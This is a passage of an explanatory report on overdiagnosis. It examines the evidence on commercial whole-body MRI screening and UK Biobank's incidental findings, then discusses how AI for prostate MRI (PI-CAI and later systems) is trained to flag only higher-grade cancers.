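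Prenuvo, the market leader, charges $2,499 for a scan, according to MedCity News' *Researchers Say Whole-Body MRI Companies Are Inflating the Scans’ Medical Benefits* (2026). SimonMed's prices start at about $1,299. Ezra, owned by the health-testing company Function Health, charges from $899 for a partial scan to $3,999 for the most complete one. Insurers don't cover any of these scans, so customers pay for them themselves. Prenuvo also sells yearly memberships for $1,199 to nearly $5,000, according to AuntMinnie's *Prenuvo prices new whole-body MRI scan memberships*, so some people will have a new scan every year.

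MedCity News reported that the three companies had scanned more than 100,000 people, which is probably well below the true figure. Prenuvo alone had completed more than 200,000 scans by September 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Research Network Helps Track Disease Patterns with Whole-Body MRI* (2026), though some were presumably repeat scans.

AI has a fairly modest role in these products so far:

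- Ezra's software, Ezra Flash, removes noise from MRI images, so the scanner can take them faster. The FDA has cleared it for the head, abdomen and pelvis, according to AuntMinnie's *Ezra gets FDA nod for AI MRI model*.
- Prenuvo's FDA-cleared AI measures fat, muscle and the volume of the abdominal organs, Imaging Technology News (2025) reported.
- SimonMed told MedCity News that it uses AI at every stage of screening, alongside specialist radiologists, and that this combination reduces false positives.
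- Function Health says it is developing algorithms that will use a customer's history to reduce false positives further.

At Prenuvo and Ezra, the cleared AI speeds up the scan or measures organs, and radiologists look for disease. Faster scanning still affects overdiagnosis because it lowers the price. Ezra aimed to offer a 15-minute scan for $500 by 2026. At a lower price, more people will buy scans and more will start a cascade of follow-up tests, though each scan will be no more likely to help the person who has it.

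### What the scans find

No randomised trial has compared people who have a whole-body MRI with people who don't, and there are no data on deaths, according to Tools for Practice's *Whole-Body MRI for Cancer Screening* (2026), an evidence summary for Canadian family doctors. Most of the evidence comes from reports on groups in which everyone was scanned.

*Whole-body magnetic resonance imaging (WB-MRI) for cancer screening in asymptomatic subjects* (Zugni, Padhani and colleagues, 2020) combined 12 studies with a total of 6,214 scans. Few of the studies reported every outcome, so the percentages have different denominators. A newer review by Martins da Fonseca and colleagues covers ten studies and about 9,000 people. *How to implement a radiologist led whole-body MRI screening program* gives the review's biopsy and cancer rates, and Tools for Practice gives the share of people who needed more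 tests.

Prenuvo has published two useful studies of its own customers. *Real-World Evidence from 80,000+ Whole-Body MRIs* (Datta, Chodakiewitz and colleagues, 2026) describes what radiologists reported in 81,786 customers, without follow-up. For *Noncontrast screening whole body MRI with diffusion-weighted imaging for multi cancer detection* (2025), Westgate, Nayeri and colleagues telephoned 1,011 customers about a year after their scans to ask about biopsies and cancer. Prenuvo calls this study Polaris.

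| | Any abnormality | Needed more tests | Had tissue taken | Confirmed cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zugni and colleagues | 94% (1,099 of 1,165) | 30% (999 of 3,331) | – | 1.1% (41 of 3,692) |
| Martins da Fonseca and colleagues | – | 12% | 2–22%, depending on the study | 1.6% of about 9,000 |
| Datta and colleagues | 61% with some possible relevance | About 5% of 81,786 | – | – |
| Westgate and colleagues | – | – | 4.9% (50 of 1,011) | 2.2% (22 of 1,011) |

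The 5% figure depends on Prenuvo's own grading scale and covers people whose findings called for a dedicated diagnostic work-up. Another 56% had a lesser finding that Prenuvo considered worth discussing with a family doctor, who might then order tests. At Weill Cornell, a New York hospital that offers the scan, about 30% of the first 160 patients had findings that were not worrying in themselves but required follow-up, according to RSNA's *Whole-Body MRI Expands, Leaving Patients Weighing Risks*.

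Many of the findings are in organs where indolent disease is common. In Datta and colleagues' cohort, the thyroid was the third most common site of possibly relevant findings, after the spine and liver. Nodules made up 95% of the thyroid findings. Among men, 53% of findings suspicious for cancer were in the prostate.

Prenuvo's doctors argue that the scan finds plenty of cancer. In *Clarifying interpretation of cancer detection utility from whole-body MRI*, Chodakiewitz, Durand and Exuzides (2025) compare the scan's cancer yield of 1.6–2.2% with 0.4–0.5% for a mammogram and about 0.8–1.1% for lung CT in heavy smokers. But a higher yield in people at lower risk can be a warning sign of overdiagnosis, as it was among Taiwanese people who had never smoked. A whole-body scan also covers many organs, so we would expect it to find more cancers than a test of one organ.

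### UK Biobank's test of how hard to look

The closest thing to an experiment comes from UK Biobank, a research project that follows 500,000 British volunteers. It set out to scan the brains, hearts and bodies of 100,000 of them with MRI, and their bones with low-dose X-rays. The scans were for research, not diagnosis, so the project had to decide how thoroughly to check them for disease.

Gibson, Littlejohns and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of detecting potentially serious incidental findings during multi-modal imaging*, tested two ways of detecting such findings in the first 1,000 people scanned, whose average age was 62. In one, radiologists reviewed every scan. In the other, the radiographers who ran the scanners flagged a scan only if they happened to notice something worrying, and a radiologist then checked it. The radiographers had no special training in reading images and were not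 told to look for problems. Neither group knew what the other had reported.

The researchers used both methods to look for findings that might be life-threatening or seriously affect a person's health. They then followed everyone with such a finding for about six months to learn the final diagnosis.

| Per 1,000 people scanned | Radiographers' flags | Review of every scan | Added by reviewing every scan |
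|---|---|---|---|
| Told of a potentially serious finding | 18 | 179 | 161 |
| Serious final diagnosis | 5 | 21 | 16 |
| Not serious, or still uncertain | 13 | 158 | 145 |
| Share that proved serious | 28% | 12% | 10% |

The more intensive search found four times as many serious diseases and twelve times as many findings that led to no new serious diagnosis. The last column matters most for choosing between the methods, because it shows what the extra searching added. For each additional serious diagnosis, about nine other people received an alarming letter about something that was benign, already known, absent or, in a few cases, still unclear.

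Heart scans accounted for 13 of the 21 serious diagnoses. The neck-to-knee body scan most resembles what the companies sell. Of the 68 people told of a finding on that scan alone, only 3 had a serious disease.

Nearly everyone who got a letter had further tests. Among those who answered the relevant questions, 79% had more imaging and 64% saw a specialist. The table groups people by final diagnosis. The denominators differ because not everyone answered every question.

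| Within about six months | Serious diagnosis | Diagnosis not serious |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive procedure or operation | 11 of 18 | 12 of 144 |
| Effect on emotional wellbeing | 7 of 15 | 14 of 109 |
| Effect on insurance or finances | 5 of 15 | 6 of 109 |
| Effect on work or daily activities | 4 of 15 | 3 of 109 |
| Health worse than before the scan | 6 of 15 | 5 of 109 |
| Health better than before the scan | 0 of 15 | 9 of 109 |

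About as many people had an invasive procedure for a harmless finding as for a serious one. The wellbeing figures probably understate worry, because another 62 participants or their doctors mentioned it in their own words elsewhere in the questionnaires.

Nobody with a serious diagnosis felt healthier at six months. One of these participants, who had faced a real risk of dying during surgery, wrote, "I feel as if I was mugged by medical technology." These reports are weak evidence against early detection, because someone who has just had surgery for an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that can burst, will often feel worse for a while even if the operation prevents a sudden death.

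### The policy UK Biobank chose

UK Biobank kept the method of relying on radiographers to flag possible problems. According to *The UK Biobank imaging enhancement of 100,000 participants*, participants agree in advance that nobody will routinely check their scans for disease. If a radiographer notices something that might be serious, a specialist radiologist decides whether the project should inform the participant and their family doctor.

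Gibson and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a false alarm can leave a healthy person worse off than if they had never been scanned, while a missed disease leaves them no worse off, since the scan was never meant to find it. They estimate that reviewing the scans of all 100,000 participants would increase serious diagnoses from 500 to 2,100, but also non-serious ones from 1,300 to 15,800. The public health service would have to investigate all of them.

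The argument is sound for a research project, but it assumes that early treatment helped the 16 people whose diseases the radiographers missed. The study could not test this because the researchers told everyone about the radiologists' findings, which left no comparison group. The benefit of those 16 diagnoses could be anything from nothing to several lives saved.

A company selling scans can't easily adopt the same policy, because its customers pay to have their scans examined. AI could also make the policy harder to keep in research. UK Biobank could argue that radiologists' time is scarce, but software can search stored scans cheaply. At the rates above, an AI system as thorough as the radiologists would add about 16,000 findings among 100,000 participants, about 1,600 of them serious. Whether it would be ethical to withhold those findings is a separate question.

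### The case for scanning

The companies' best evidence comes from Westgate and colleagues' cohort. The researchers judged 64% of the 22 cancers to be still localised, and 68% were of types with no standard screening test. Forty-one people had a biopsy purely for diagnosis, and about half of those biopsies showed cancer, so radiologists were not referring customers for biopsy indiscriminately. Some of these people may well live longer because they paid for a scan.

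The cohort can't show how many of the 22 cancers were overdiagnosed. *Full-Body MRI Detects Cancers Missed by Standard Screenings* (Pennic, 2025) described the customers as people without symptoms, but 18% had booked the scan because of specific symptoms, and 3 of the cancers were in that group. Some of the other cancers would also have been found soon without the scan. Somewhat under 1% of Americans in their late fifties are diagnosed with cancer in a given year, so perhaps ten of these 1,011 people would have been diagnosed during the follow-up anyway. The rest could be dangerous cancers caught early or indolent ones, and the total could also be higher because worried people with a higher risk are more likely to buy a scan.

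Prenuvo's doctors also object to judging the scan only by whether it finds cancer. In *Evaluating Whole-Body MRI Screening on Its Own Merits*, Patel, Brook and Durand (2026) point out that it can show conditions such as fatty liver, aneurysms and fibroids, many of them common. They argue that critics who start from the low base rate of cancer therefore underestimate the chance that a scan will find something real. They add that researchers have documented little physical, financial or psychological harm from these scans.

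They are right about the base rate, but finding a real abnormality is not enough to justify a scan. UK Biobank counted serious diseases of every kind, including heart disease and aneurysms, and only 12% of the radiologists' findings proved serious. Screening for each condition also needs its own justification. Fatty liver made up 92% of the possibly relevant liver findings in Prenuvo's larger cohort, and doctors can often give the usual first advice, to lose weight and drink less, without an MRI. An aneurysm is a much better reason to look, because surgeons can repair a large one before it bursts.

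Evidence of harm is limited, but there is more than the letter suggests. *The effects of incidental findings from whole-body MRI* (Richter, Sierocinski and colleagues, 2020) reports on a population study in north-eastern Germany in which 3,371 people had the scan. The researchers told 1,022 of them (30%) about a finding, usually a suspected tumour. After adjustment for age, medical history and other factors, people who learned of an MRI finding had about twice as many biopsies.

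In the two years before the study examination, 16 of those 1,022 people had a biopsy that showed cancer. In the two years after, 38 did, an increase of 22. The number who had a biopsy showing no tumour rose by 48, from 80 to 128. Cancer diagnoses also rose somewhat among people who had no MRI finding, so the scans probably do not account for all 22 additional cases. The study does not show whether finding those cancers earlier helped.

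Dan Durand, Prenuvo's chief medical officer, told MedCity News that similar criticism in the 1980s or 1990s might have deprived women of mammography. The comparison weakens Prenuvo's case, because the first randomised trial of mammography screening began in New York in 1963, and by 1985 a large Swedish trial had reported fewer deaths. Prenuvo has published 50 papers, but none is a randomised trial that measures deaths. Its Hercules study, planned for 100,000 people, is observational.

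Otis Brawley, an oncologist at Johns Hopkins University, told MedCity News that such a trial would need 50,000 to 150,000 people and take 10 to 30 years. Davenport, who wrote a critical article in *JAMA* with the radiologist Scott Reeder in May 2026, thinks the companies have little reason to run one, because nobody would buy the scan if it failed, and if it succeeded, insurers would have to cover it and prices would collapse. Prenuvo's customers have already paid for more scans than the largest of these trials would require, so the number of scans is not the obstacle. Ateev Mehrotra, a health researcher at Brown University, wants public funding for a trial instead.

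The case for scanning is already strong for people with Li-Fraumeni syndrome, an inherited condition that causes many kinds of cancer. Zugni and colleagues report that several guidelines recommend regular whole-body MRI for this group. Cancer is far more common among them than in the average person who buys a scan.

### Reassurance

Most customers get good news about cancer, and many value it. Prenuvo (2025) reports a negative predictive value of 99.8%, the share of people with a clear result who had no cancer that the follow-up revealed. This figure is high largely because few customers had cancer. Only 24 of the 1,011 had a known cancer, including two that the scan missed, so the chance of being free of known cancer was already 97.6% before the scan.

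A clear scan still lowered the estimated risk of having cancer, from about 24 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. If only ten of the cancers would have come to light without the scan, the risk of having a cancer that the customer would have noticed fell from about 10 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Both figures rely on follow-up telephone calls after a median of 14 months, too soon for many slow-growing cancers to cause symptoms. Tools for Practice notes that the studies in the reviews can't establish the scan's sensitivity, because researchers don't know how many people with clear scans later had cancer.

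Both missed cancers were in the breast. A woman who skips a mammogram because her scan was clear gives up a test that prevents deaths for one that has not been shown to prevent them. The same is true of anyone who skips a colonoscopy for that reason. It is not known how often customers do this, but a company could reduce the risk by telling them plainly which tests the scan does not replace.

Lasting distress seems to be uncommon. Prenuvo surveyed some participants in its Hercules study about 14 months after their scans, and 92.3% reported no anxiety about a false alarm, according to Imaging Technology News' *Whole-Body MRI Study Participants Say Benefits Outweigh Worry* (2026). Seventeen people reported such anxiety, which implies about 220 respondents, and 13 of the 17 still thought the scan was worth it. These participants had chosen to be scanned, so they may be more favourable than average,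 but UK Biobank's volunteers gave similar answers, and 142 of the 145 who responded were glad to know about their finding.

Gratitude is a poor guide to benefit, and overdiagnosed customers may be the most grateful. Most of the UK Biobank volunteers who were glad to know about their findings had nothing serious. Their family doctors judged that the news had done more harm than good in 34 of 75 such cases.

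### The customer's right to choose

An adult may reasonably want to know about a small risk and accept the chance of unnecessary tests. Radiology Business' *Radiologists speak out against whole-body MRI screening in prominent editorial* reports that Davenport and Reeder agree people have a right to make informed decisions about their health, but object that customers often lack the information to decide. Their advice is "buyer beware." The Netherlands does not allow whole-body MRI for screening healthy people, according to a Dutch radiologist quoted by RSNA.

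The sellers' advertising supports Davenport and Reeder's concern. *Magnetic lure of MRI scans* (Schwitzer, 2026) describes a study of 11 Australian websites that promoted the scans. Researchers counted 188 statements about possible benefits and 14 about possible harms. Five sites mentioned no harms, and ten left out the professional advice against scanning people without symptoms. Prenuvo says it educates customers and obtains their consent, and in Westgate and colleagues' cohort, 92% of customers' results were discussed with a doctor. But customers need to hear about cascades before the scan, when they can still decline it.

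UK Biobank's experience suggests that people find this hard to imagine in advance. About a quarter of participants wrongly believed they could choose whether to hear about a serious finding. In interviews, some who received a letter said they had assumed the worst and were surprised to learn the finding might be harmless. Only 37% of those with a finding thought researchers should always tell participants, and a third of those who answered that question twice changed their minds within months.

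Customers pay for the whole-body scan, but insurers or public hospitals usually pay for the tests that follow. Manjiri Dighe, a radiologist at the University of Washington, told RSNA that these patients come to her hospital for follow-up imaging and may take appointments from people who urgently need an MRI for cancer treatment. Tools for Practice estimates that a clinic could do about three ordinary MRI scans in the time one whole-body scan takes.

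The fact that insurance pays for follow-up tests is not enough to justify banning the scans, since it also pays for skiing injuries and other results of free choices. But a scanning company could include the first round of follow-up tests in its price. Customers would then see more of the real cost before buying, and the company would lose money on every needless test, giving it a reason to report fewer trivial findings. It might also leave out findings that matter, so an independent reviewer would need to check what it chose not to report.

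## Prostate MRI: training AI to look for dangerous cancer only

Most AI systems that look for cancer learn from images labelled "cancer" or "not cancer", usually based on a pathologist's report. In 2019 Adewole Adamson, a dermatologist at the University of Texas, and Gilbert Welch, who co-wrote the study of Korean thyroid cancer, argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that such labels build overdiagnosis into the software. Researchers have since tested a possible remedy in prostate MRI by training AI to look only for cancers above a certain grade.

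### The labelling problem

Adamson and Welch's argument, which Healthcare IT News quotes at length, runs roughly as follows:

1. Doctors want to know whether a tumour will cause symptoms or death if they leave it alone.
2. A pathologist can't watch the tumour develop. The diagnosis depends on how a thin slice of tissue looks on one day.
3. Some tumours look like cancer under the microscope but would never harm the patient.
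4. A model trained on pathologists' diagnoses therefore learns to find harmless cancers as well as dangerous ones.

A more accurate model has the same problem, because developers measure accuracy by agreement with the same labels. Adamson and Welch expected AI diagnoses to be more consistent than human ones but wrote that the AI diagnoses "won't necessarily be closer to the truth." They also worried that fast, cheap software would lead doctors to examine more tissue from more patients.

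Pathologists disagree most about early disease. Elmore and colleagues (2015) compared 115 US pathologists' readings of breast biopsies with those of an expert panel. The pathologists agreed with the panel on 96% of invasive cancers and 84% of in situ cancers, but on only 48% of samples with atypia, meaning abnormal cells that fall short of cancer.

In the Miami Herald's *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*, Adamson and Welch proposed using this disagreement to train the model. A diverse panel of pathologists would examine every training biopsy, and the model would learn three categories: unanimously cancer, unanimously not cancer, and disputed. Riboldi (2020) explains in *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis* that pathologists might look more closely at disputed cases and that those patients might get milder treatment.

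This would reduce overdiagnosis only if disagreement is a sign that a tumour is harmless. That is plausible for borderline breast biopsies, but disagreement is a poor sign in the prostate, where pathologists readily agree that many harmless tumours are cancer. A panel would unanimously label those tumours "cancer", and the model would learn to find them.

Few developers seem to have adopted the three categories. Bulten and colleagues (2022) ran a competition for software that grades prostate biopsies. They compared the software's grades with those of expert panels, but each panel had to settle on a single grade, which discarded any disagreement among its members. Developers of AI for prostate MRI have mostly changed the threshold between positive and negative labels instead.

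### Prostate cancer grades and the PSA test

Developers can train AI to flag only dangerous prostate cancers because the disease has a grading scale that predicts danger fairly well. Pathologists score the cancer's two main patterns from 3 to 5, based on how far the glands have lost their normal structure, and add the two scores. A score of 3+3 is grade group 1, 3+4 is group 2, 4+3 is group 3, any total of 8 is group 4, and a total of 9 or 10 is group 5.

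Grade group 1 prostate cancer almost never spreads. Ross and colleagues (2012) searched the records of more than 14,000 men whose removed prostates had appeared to contain no higher-grade cancer, and found 22 whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes. They could re-examine 19 of those tumours, and all 19 contained higher-grade cancer.

Undetected prostate cancer is also very common. Bell and colleagues (2015) combined autopsy studies of men who had died of other causes and estimated that 5% of men under 30 and 59% of men over 79 had it.

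The PSA blood test led doctors to many of these cancers. PSA is a protein made by the prostate, and its level in the blood rises with cancer but also with the benign enlargement that most older men have. From the late 1980s, urologists commonly responded to a raised PSA with a systematic biopsy, taking needle samples from all over the prostate without knowing where a tumour might be. A man whose PSA was high only because of benign enlargement could easily have a small grade group 1 cancer as well, and a needle might hit it. That cancer was an incidental finding, although it seemed to explain the raised PSA.

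Repeated PSA screening saves lives. A review described in McCrear's *PSA Screening at 20 Years* (2026) found about 2 fewer prostate cancer deaths and 6 fewer metastatic cancers for every 1,000 men invited. In the longest-running trial, screening prevented one death for every 456 men invited over 23 years, according to Live Well News' *The PSA test* (2026). Roobol and colleagues, who analysed that trial, counted about 12 extra diagnoses for each death prevented.

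Surgery and radiotherapy can cause impotence, leaking urine and bowel problems, so doctors now usually offer active surveillance to men with grade group 1 cancer. These men have regular PSA tests, scans and biopsies, and are treated only if the cancer seems to be getting worse. The best evidence for this approach comes from a British trial of 1,643 men, about three-quarters of whom had grade group 1 cancer at diagnosis. Hamdy and colleagues (2023) reported that after 15 years, prostate cancer had killed 3.1% of the men assigned to monitoring, 2.9% of those assigned to radiotherapy and 2.2% of those assigned to surgery. But the cancer had spread in 9.4% of the monitoring group, compared with about 5% of each of the other groups.

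Many men with low-risk cancer still choose treatment, although the share in the United States who started with surveillance rose from 27% in 2014 to 60% in 2021 (Cooperberg and colleagues, 2023). The American Cancer Society now recommends regular PSA testing (Shroff, 2026, *American Cancer Society Updates Prostate Cancer Screening Guidelines*), so more men may soon face this choice.

### Skipping the biopsy after a clear MRI

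MRI can reduce overdiagnosis because it tends to miss harmless cancers. High-grade tumours are usually dense, which restricts the movement of water inside them, and one type of MRI image measures that movement. Grade group 1 tumours are often small and sparse, so they blend in with normal tissue. If doctors take samples only from areas that look suspicious on MRI, they leave many low-grade cancers undiscovered.

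GÖTEBORG-2, a Swedish randomised trial that did not use AI, tested this approach. *Prostate Cancer Screening with PSA and MRI Followed by Targeted Biopsy Only* (Hugosson, Månsson and colleagues, 2022) reports that 17,980 of the 37,887 men invited for PSA testing, all aged 50 to 60, took part. Men with a PSA of 3 ng/mL or more had an MRI. Those in the reference group then had a systematic biopsy whatever the MRI showed, plus extra samples from any suspicious area. The other men had a biopsy only if the MRI showed a suspicious area, and only from that area.

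*Results after Four Years of Screening for Prostate Cancer* (2024) adds the repeat screening rounds, in which men returned after two, four or eight years depending on their PSA. It covers fewer men in the targeted group. The figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from its relative risks.

| | Targeted biopsy only | Systematic biopsy as well |
|---|---|---|
| **First round: men** | 11,986 | 5,994 |
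| Grade group 1 cancers | 66 (0.6%) | 72 (1.2%) |
| **After about four years: men** | 6,575 | 6,578 |
| All prostate cancers | 185 | 298 |
| Grade group 1 | about 70 | about 160 |
| Grade group 2 and above | about 115 | about 140 |
| Advanced or high-risk cancers | 15 | 23 |

Targeted biopsy more than halved the detection of grade group 1 cancer. Men in the targeted group were about half as likely as the others to have such a cancer found in the first round, and a quarter as likely in later rounds. A likely reason for the larger difference in later rounds is that a man with a large, benign prostate keeps having a raised PSA. Under the older method, he has another biopsy each time, which is another chance to find a harmless cancer.

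The drawback is that doctors find some higher-grade cancers later or not at all. In the first round, 10 men in the reference group had a cancer of grade group 2 or above that only the systematic biopsy detected. All 10 cancers were intermediate risk, most were small, and doctors mainly managed them with surveillance. After four years, the targeted group had about 25 fewer cancers of grade group 2 or above, though the difference could be due to chance. It also had fewer advanced cancers, which is reassuring, but the numbers are small and prostate cancer often takes more than a decade to kill.

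Both groups had PSA screening, so comparing them can't show how much overdiagnosis remains. About 1% of the men in the targeted group were still diagnosed with grade group 1 cancer within four years. The researchers also assigned about 19,000 men to a control group without screening, according to UroToday's *EAU 2024* (2024), so a later comparison with that group may show how much overdiagnosis remains.

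### How PI-CAI changed the labels

The result in Gothenburg depends on radiologists, who vary in how they read prostate MRI. PI-CAI (Prostate Imaging: Cancer AI) was the first large study to compare radiologists with an AI system trained to find only cancers of grade group 2 or above. In the training data, scans from men with grade group 1 cancer counted as negative, just like scans from men with no cancer, so training discouraged the system from flagging either.

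Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2024) collected 10,207 scans from 9,129 patients for *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)*. They used 9,207 scans for training and tuning and kept 1,000 for testing. Several teams built algorithms, and the researchers combined the five best. They relied on biopsy results and at least three years of follow-up to confirm that a man had no significant cancer.

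Sixty-two radiologists from 20 countries then read 400 of the test scans. The researchers set the AI's reporting threshold so that it caught the same share of significant cancers as the average radiologist, 89.4%. At that setting the AI produced 50.4% fewer false alarms and flagged 20.0% fewer men with grade group 1 cancer.

By a rough calculation, 267 of the 400 men did not have significant cancer. The average radiologist flagged about 113 of them and the AI about 56. False alarms in this study include flags on men with grade group 1 cancer, because the researchers counted only grade group 2 and above as significant cancer.

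The AI flagged 50% fewer noncancerous changes than radiologists did, but only 20% fewer low-grade cancers. The reduction in low-grade cancers matters more for overdiagnosis. Skipping biopsies after a clear MRI had a larger effect in Gothenburg and required only a change in the rules.

The AI's advantage also disappeared when it was compared with the radiologists who had originally read the scans in hospital. At the same sensitivity of 96.1%, its specificity on all 1,000 test scans was 68.9% and theirs was 69.0%. Those radiologists knew the patient's history and could consult colleagues, whereas the 62 readers worked alone online. The original readings also helped determine who had a biopsy, so a cancer those radiologists missed was less likely to be found and counted against them. Diagnostic Imaging (2024) notes as another limit that one manufacturer's machines produced over 93% of the scans.

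### What happens when radiologists use the AI

Radiologists who see the AI's result can still overrule it. In *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2025), 61 readers assessed 360 scans with and without the PI-CAI system. With its help, their sensitivity rose from 94.3% to 96.8% and their specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%, which amounts to 3 more significant cancers detected and about 10 fewer false alarms.

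But an average of 35 of the 52 men with grade group 1 cancer were diagnosed with it, both with and without AI, so all of the reduction in false alarms came from men without cancer. A label that works in training may do little to reduce overdiagnosis if the person making the final decision still finds the low-grade tumour suspicious.

Other studies found less benefit, or a different kind. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, a commercial system did not significantly improve the accuracy of six readers on scans of 100 patients. Twilt and Saha (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-driven Triaging Workflow for MRI-based Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, simulated a workflow in which AI alone decided the 195 clearest of 400 cases and radiologists decided the rest. Specificity rose from 57.7% to 69.2% with little change in sensitivity. This suggests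 the AI might spare more men a biopsy if radiologists never reconsidered its clearest negative results, but few hospitals would accept that without a trial.

### Screening populations and routine hospitals

The PI-CAI scans came from men whose doctors already suspected cancer. A newer study, SCARLET-1, tested a successor system on scans from earlier trials, including two screening trials. Hall (2026), in *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI*, reports that the AI's effect on unnecessary biopsies differed between trials at the same threshold. In the Swedish screening trial, the AI found about 26% more high-grade cancers than radiologists but would have more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. In a British trial, it would have cut unnecessary biopsies by over 19% while finding about as many significant cancers.

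One difference between the trials is that the British men had an MRI as their first test, while the Swedish men had one only after a suspicious blood test. A hospital can't tell from the published threshold which result it would get.

The AI's true error rate in screening is also uncertain because men with a clear MRI rarely have a biopsy. The study protocol, *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025), estimates that about 67% of the Swedish men and 59% of the British men had neither a biopsy nor enough follow-up to confirm the result. If the AI flags one of these men, nobody knows whether it has found a cancer that the radiologist missed. The researchers therefore mainly measured how often the AI agreed with the standard diagnosis, which for these men came from at least two expert radiologists.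 Part of the problem Adamson and Welch described recurs here, with the AI compared against radiologists' judgement instead of pathologists'.

Results from routine use are starting to appear. *Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection* describes ProAI, a system that hospital staff used on 1,978 consecutive scans. Its AUC for significant cancer was 0.92, and radiologists' workload was 32% lower. Neither figure measures overdiagnosis. AI may be less accurate in men who already have a diagnosis. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Software for Prostate MRI Offer Consistent Performance*, reports that another system had an AUC of 0.81 across 600 patients but did significantly worse in men on active surveillance. A reliable scan might spare those men repeat biopsies.

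HospiMedica's *International Study Assesses AI for Prostate Cancer MRI Interpretation* (2026) reported that an international trial called PARADIGM began in June 2026. A radiologist and an AI system will separately read scans from 500 men, and the radiologist will then combine the results, according to EMJ's *AI vs Radiologists in Prostate MRI Cancer Detection*. The trial can show what the AI flags that the radiologist doesn't, but it can't show whether using AI leaves men better off, because every man gets both readings.

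In October 2026, NICE proposed that hospitals in England use five AI tools for prostate MRI for two years while they gather evidence. pharmaphorum's *Five AI tools to spot prostate cancer backed for NHS use* lists biopsy numbers and patient outcomes among the required data. Prabhakar Rajan, a urologist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to NICE draft guidance and evidence generation plan*, said researchers still need to establish whether the tools reduce overdiagnosis of indolent tumours. Two years is too short to show an effect on deaths, but long enough to compare grade group 1 diagnoses per 1,000 men scanned if some hospitals go without the software.

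### Higher-grade cancers that never do harm

Training on grade group 2 and above assumes that those are the cancers worth finding. Many are, but grade is only a proxy for how a cancer would behave. *EAU-EANM-ESTRO-ESUR-ISUP-SIOG Guidelines on Prostate Cancer-2026 Update. Part I* (Cornford, van den Bergh and colleagues, 2026) recommends active surveillance for some men with grade group 2 cancer as well. If doctors are willing to monitor a tumour rather than treat it, the patient gains little from an AI system finding it early.

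In a recent Finnish screening trial, researchers randomly selected about a quarter of more than 60,000 men and invited them to take a PSA test, followed if necessary by a second blood test and an MRI. Fitness, Health and Nutrition's *What Happened When Prostate Screening Added a Blood Panel and MRI* (2026) reports 11.3 aggressive cancers per 1,000 invited men and 6.2 per 1,000 men given usual care, with few extra low-grade cancers in the invited group.

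That is a much better mix than older PSA screening produced. But as with the extra breast cancers in Sweden, some of the 5 extra cancers per 1,000 may be overdiagnoses. A later fall in advanced disease would be the best sign that most were not.

The boundary between grade groups 1 and 2 is also a matter of judgement. A pathologist who notices a few poorly formed glands may call a tumour 3+4, while a colleague looking at the same slide calls it 3+3. So the disagreement that worried Adamson and Welch still affects the training labels, but at a different boundary. The labels also depend on how much tissue was examined. In PI-CAI, the label came from the whole prostate if a surgeon had removed it and otherwise from needle samples, which can miss the worst part of a tumour.

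### Training on metastasis or death

A more direct remedy is to label each image with what eventually happened to the patient. Esteva and colleagues (2022) did something close to this with biopsy slides rather than MRI. They used slides and medical details from 5,654 men in five American radiotherapy trials, who were followed for a median of 11.4 years. Their model was better than the standard risk groups at predicting which cancers would spread.

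Every man in those trials had treatment, though, and treatment changes the labels. Suppose 100 men have tumours that would spread if left alone, and treatment cures 70 of them. The records will show 30 cancers that spread. A model trained on those records learns to recognise cancers that spread despite treatment and to rate the 70 curable ones as safe. If doctors used it to decide who could go without treatment, they would withhold treatment from the men it helps most.

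AI researchers have seen this error in other areas of medicine. Caruana and colleagues (2015) described a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Hospitals had been sending the patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment had lowered their death rate.

The most reliable labels would come from men who had no treatment, but there are far too few of them. In the British trial, 17 of the 545 men assigned to monitoring died of prostate cancer in 15 years. At that rate, a training set with 1,000 deaths would need about 32,000 monitored men. About 60% of the monitored men later had surgery or radiotherapy, often because their cancer seemed to be progressing, so researchers are least likely to see the untreated outcome in the most informative cases. The MRI scans would also be at least 15 years old by the time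 such a study finished.

Outcomes depend on the patient as well as the tumour, so a model would have to account for age and general health, and estimate how the cancer would behave in someone who lived longer.

Researchers could already take a more modest step by linking the PI-CAI scans, which date from 2012 to 2021, to cancer and death registries. If men with the same grade and treatment had outcomes that varied with their AI score, the scan would contain information about danger that the grade leaves out. Linking the records would not remove the distortion from treatment, but it could show whether training on outcomes is worth the wait.

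### The dispute over the word "cancer"

Some doctors would rather rename the diagnosis than change the software. Eggener and colleagues (2022) argued that pathologists should stop calling grade group 1 prostate tumours "cancer", because they almost never spread and the word frightens men into treatment they don't need. In 2016 an international group of pathologists made a similar change, removing "carcinoma" from the name of one type of thyroid tumour after finding that it hardly ever came back.

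Epstein and Kibel (2022) replied that grade group 1 looks and behaves like cancer under the microscope, since it can grow into surrounding nerves and beyond the edge of the prostate. They also objected, more practically, that a needle biopsy samples only a small part of the gland. When surgeons remove the prostate of a man whose biopsy showed only grade group 1, pathologists often find higher-grade cancer as well. A man told he doesn't have cancer may stop coming for the tests that would reveal the higher-grade cancer.

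Supporters of a new name want surveillance to continue, and people such as patients with bowel adenomas do return for check-ups without a cancer diagnosis. Researchers could test whether men with a renamed prostate tumour would return as reliably. The objection about biopsies also weakens as MRI improves, because a biopsy aimed at the most suspicious area is less likely to miss the worst part of a tumour.

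If grade group 1 were no longer called cancer, an AI system trained in the way PI-CAI was would not need to change, because its developers already count grade group 1 as negative. The new name would matter more for software that sorts biopsy slides into "cancer" and "not cancer", because its developers would have to relabel their training slides. Official counts of prostate cancer would also fall sharply, which would look like a reduction in overdiagnosis even if just as many men had biopsies and years of follow-up for the same harmless tumours.

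## How doctors, jurors and chatbots respond to a flagged finding

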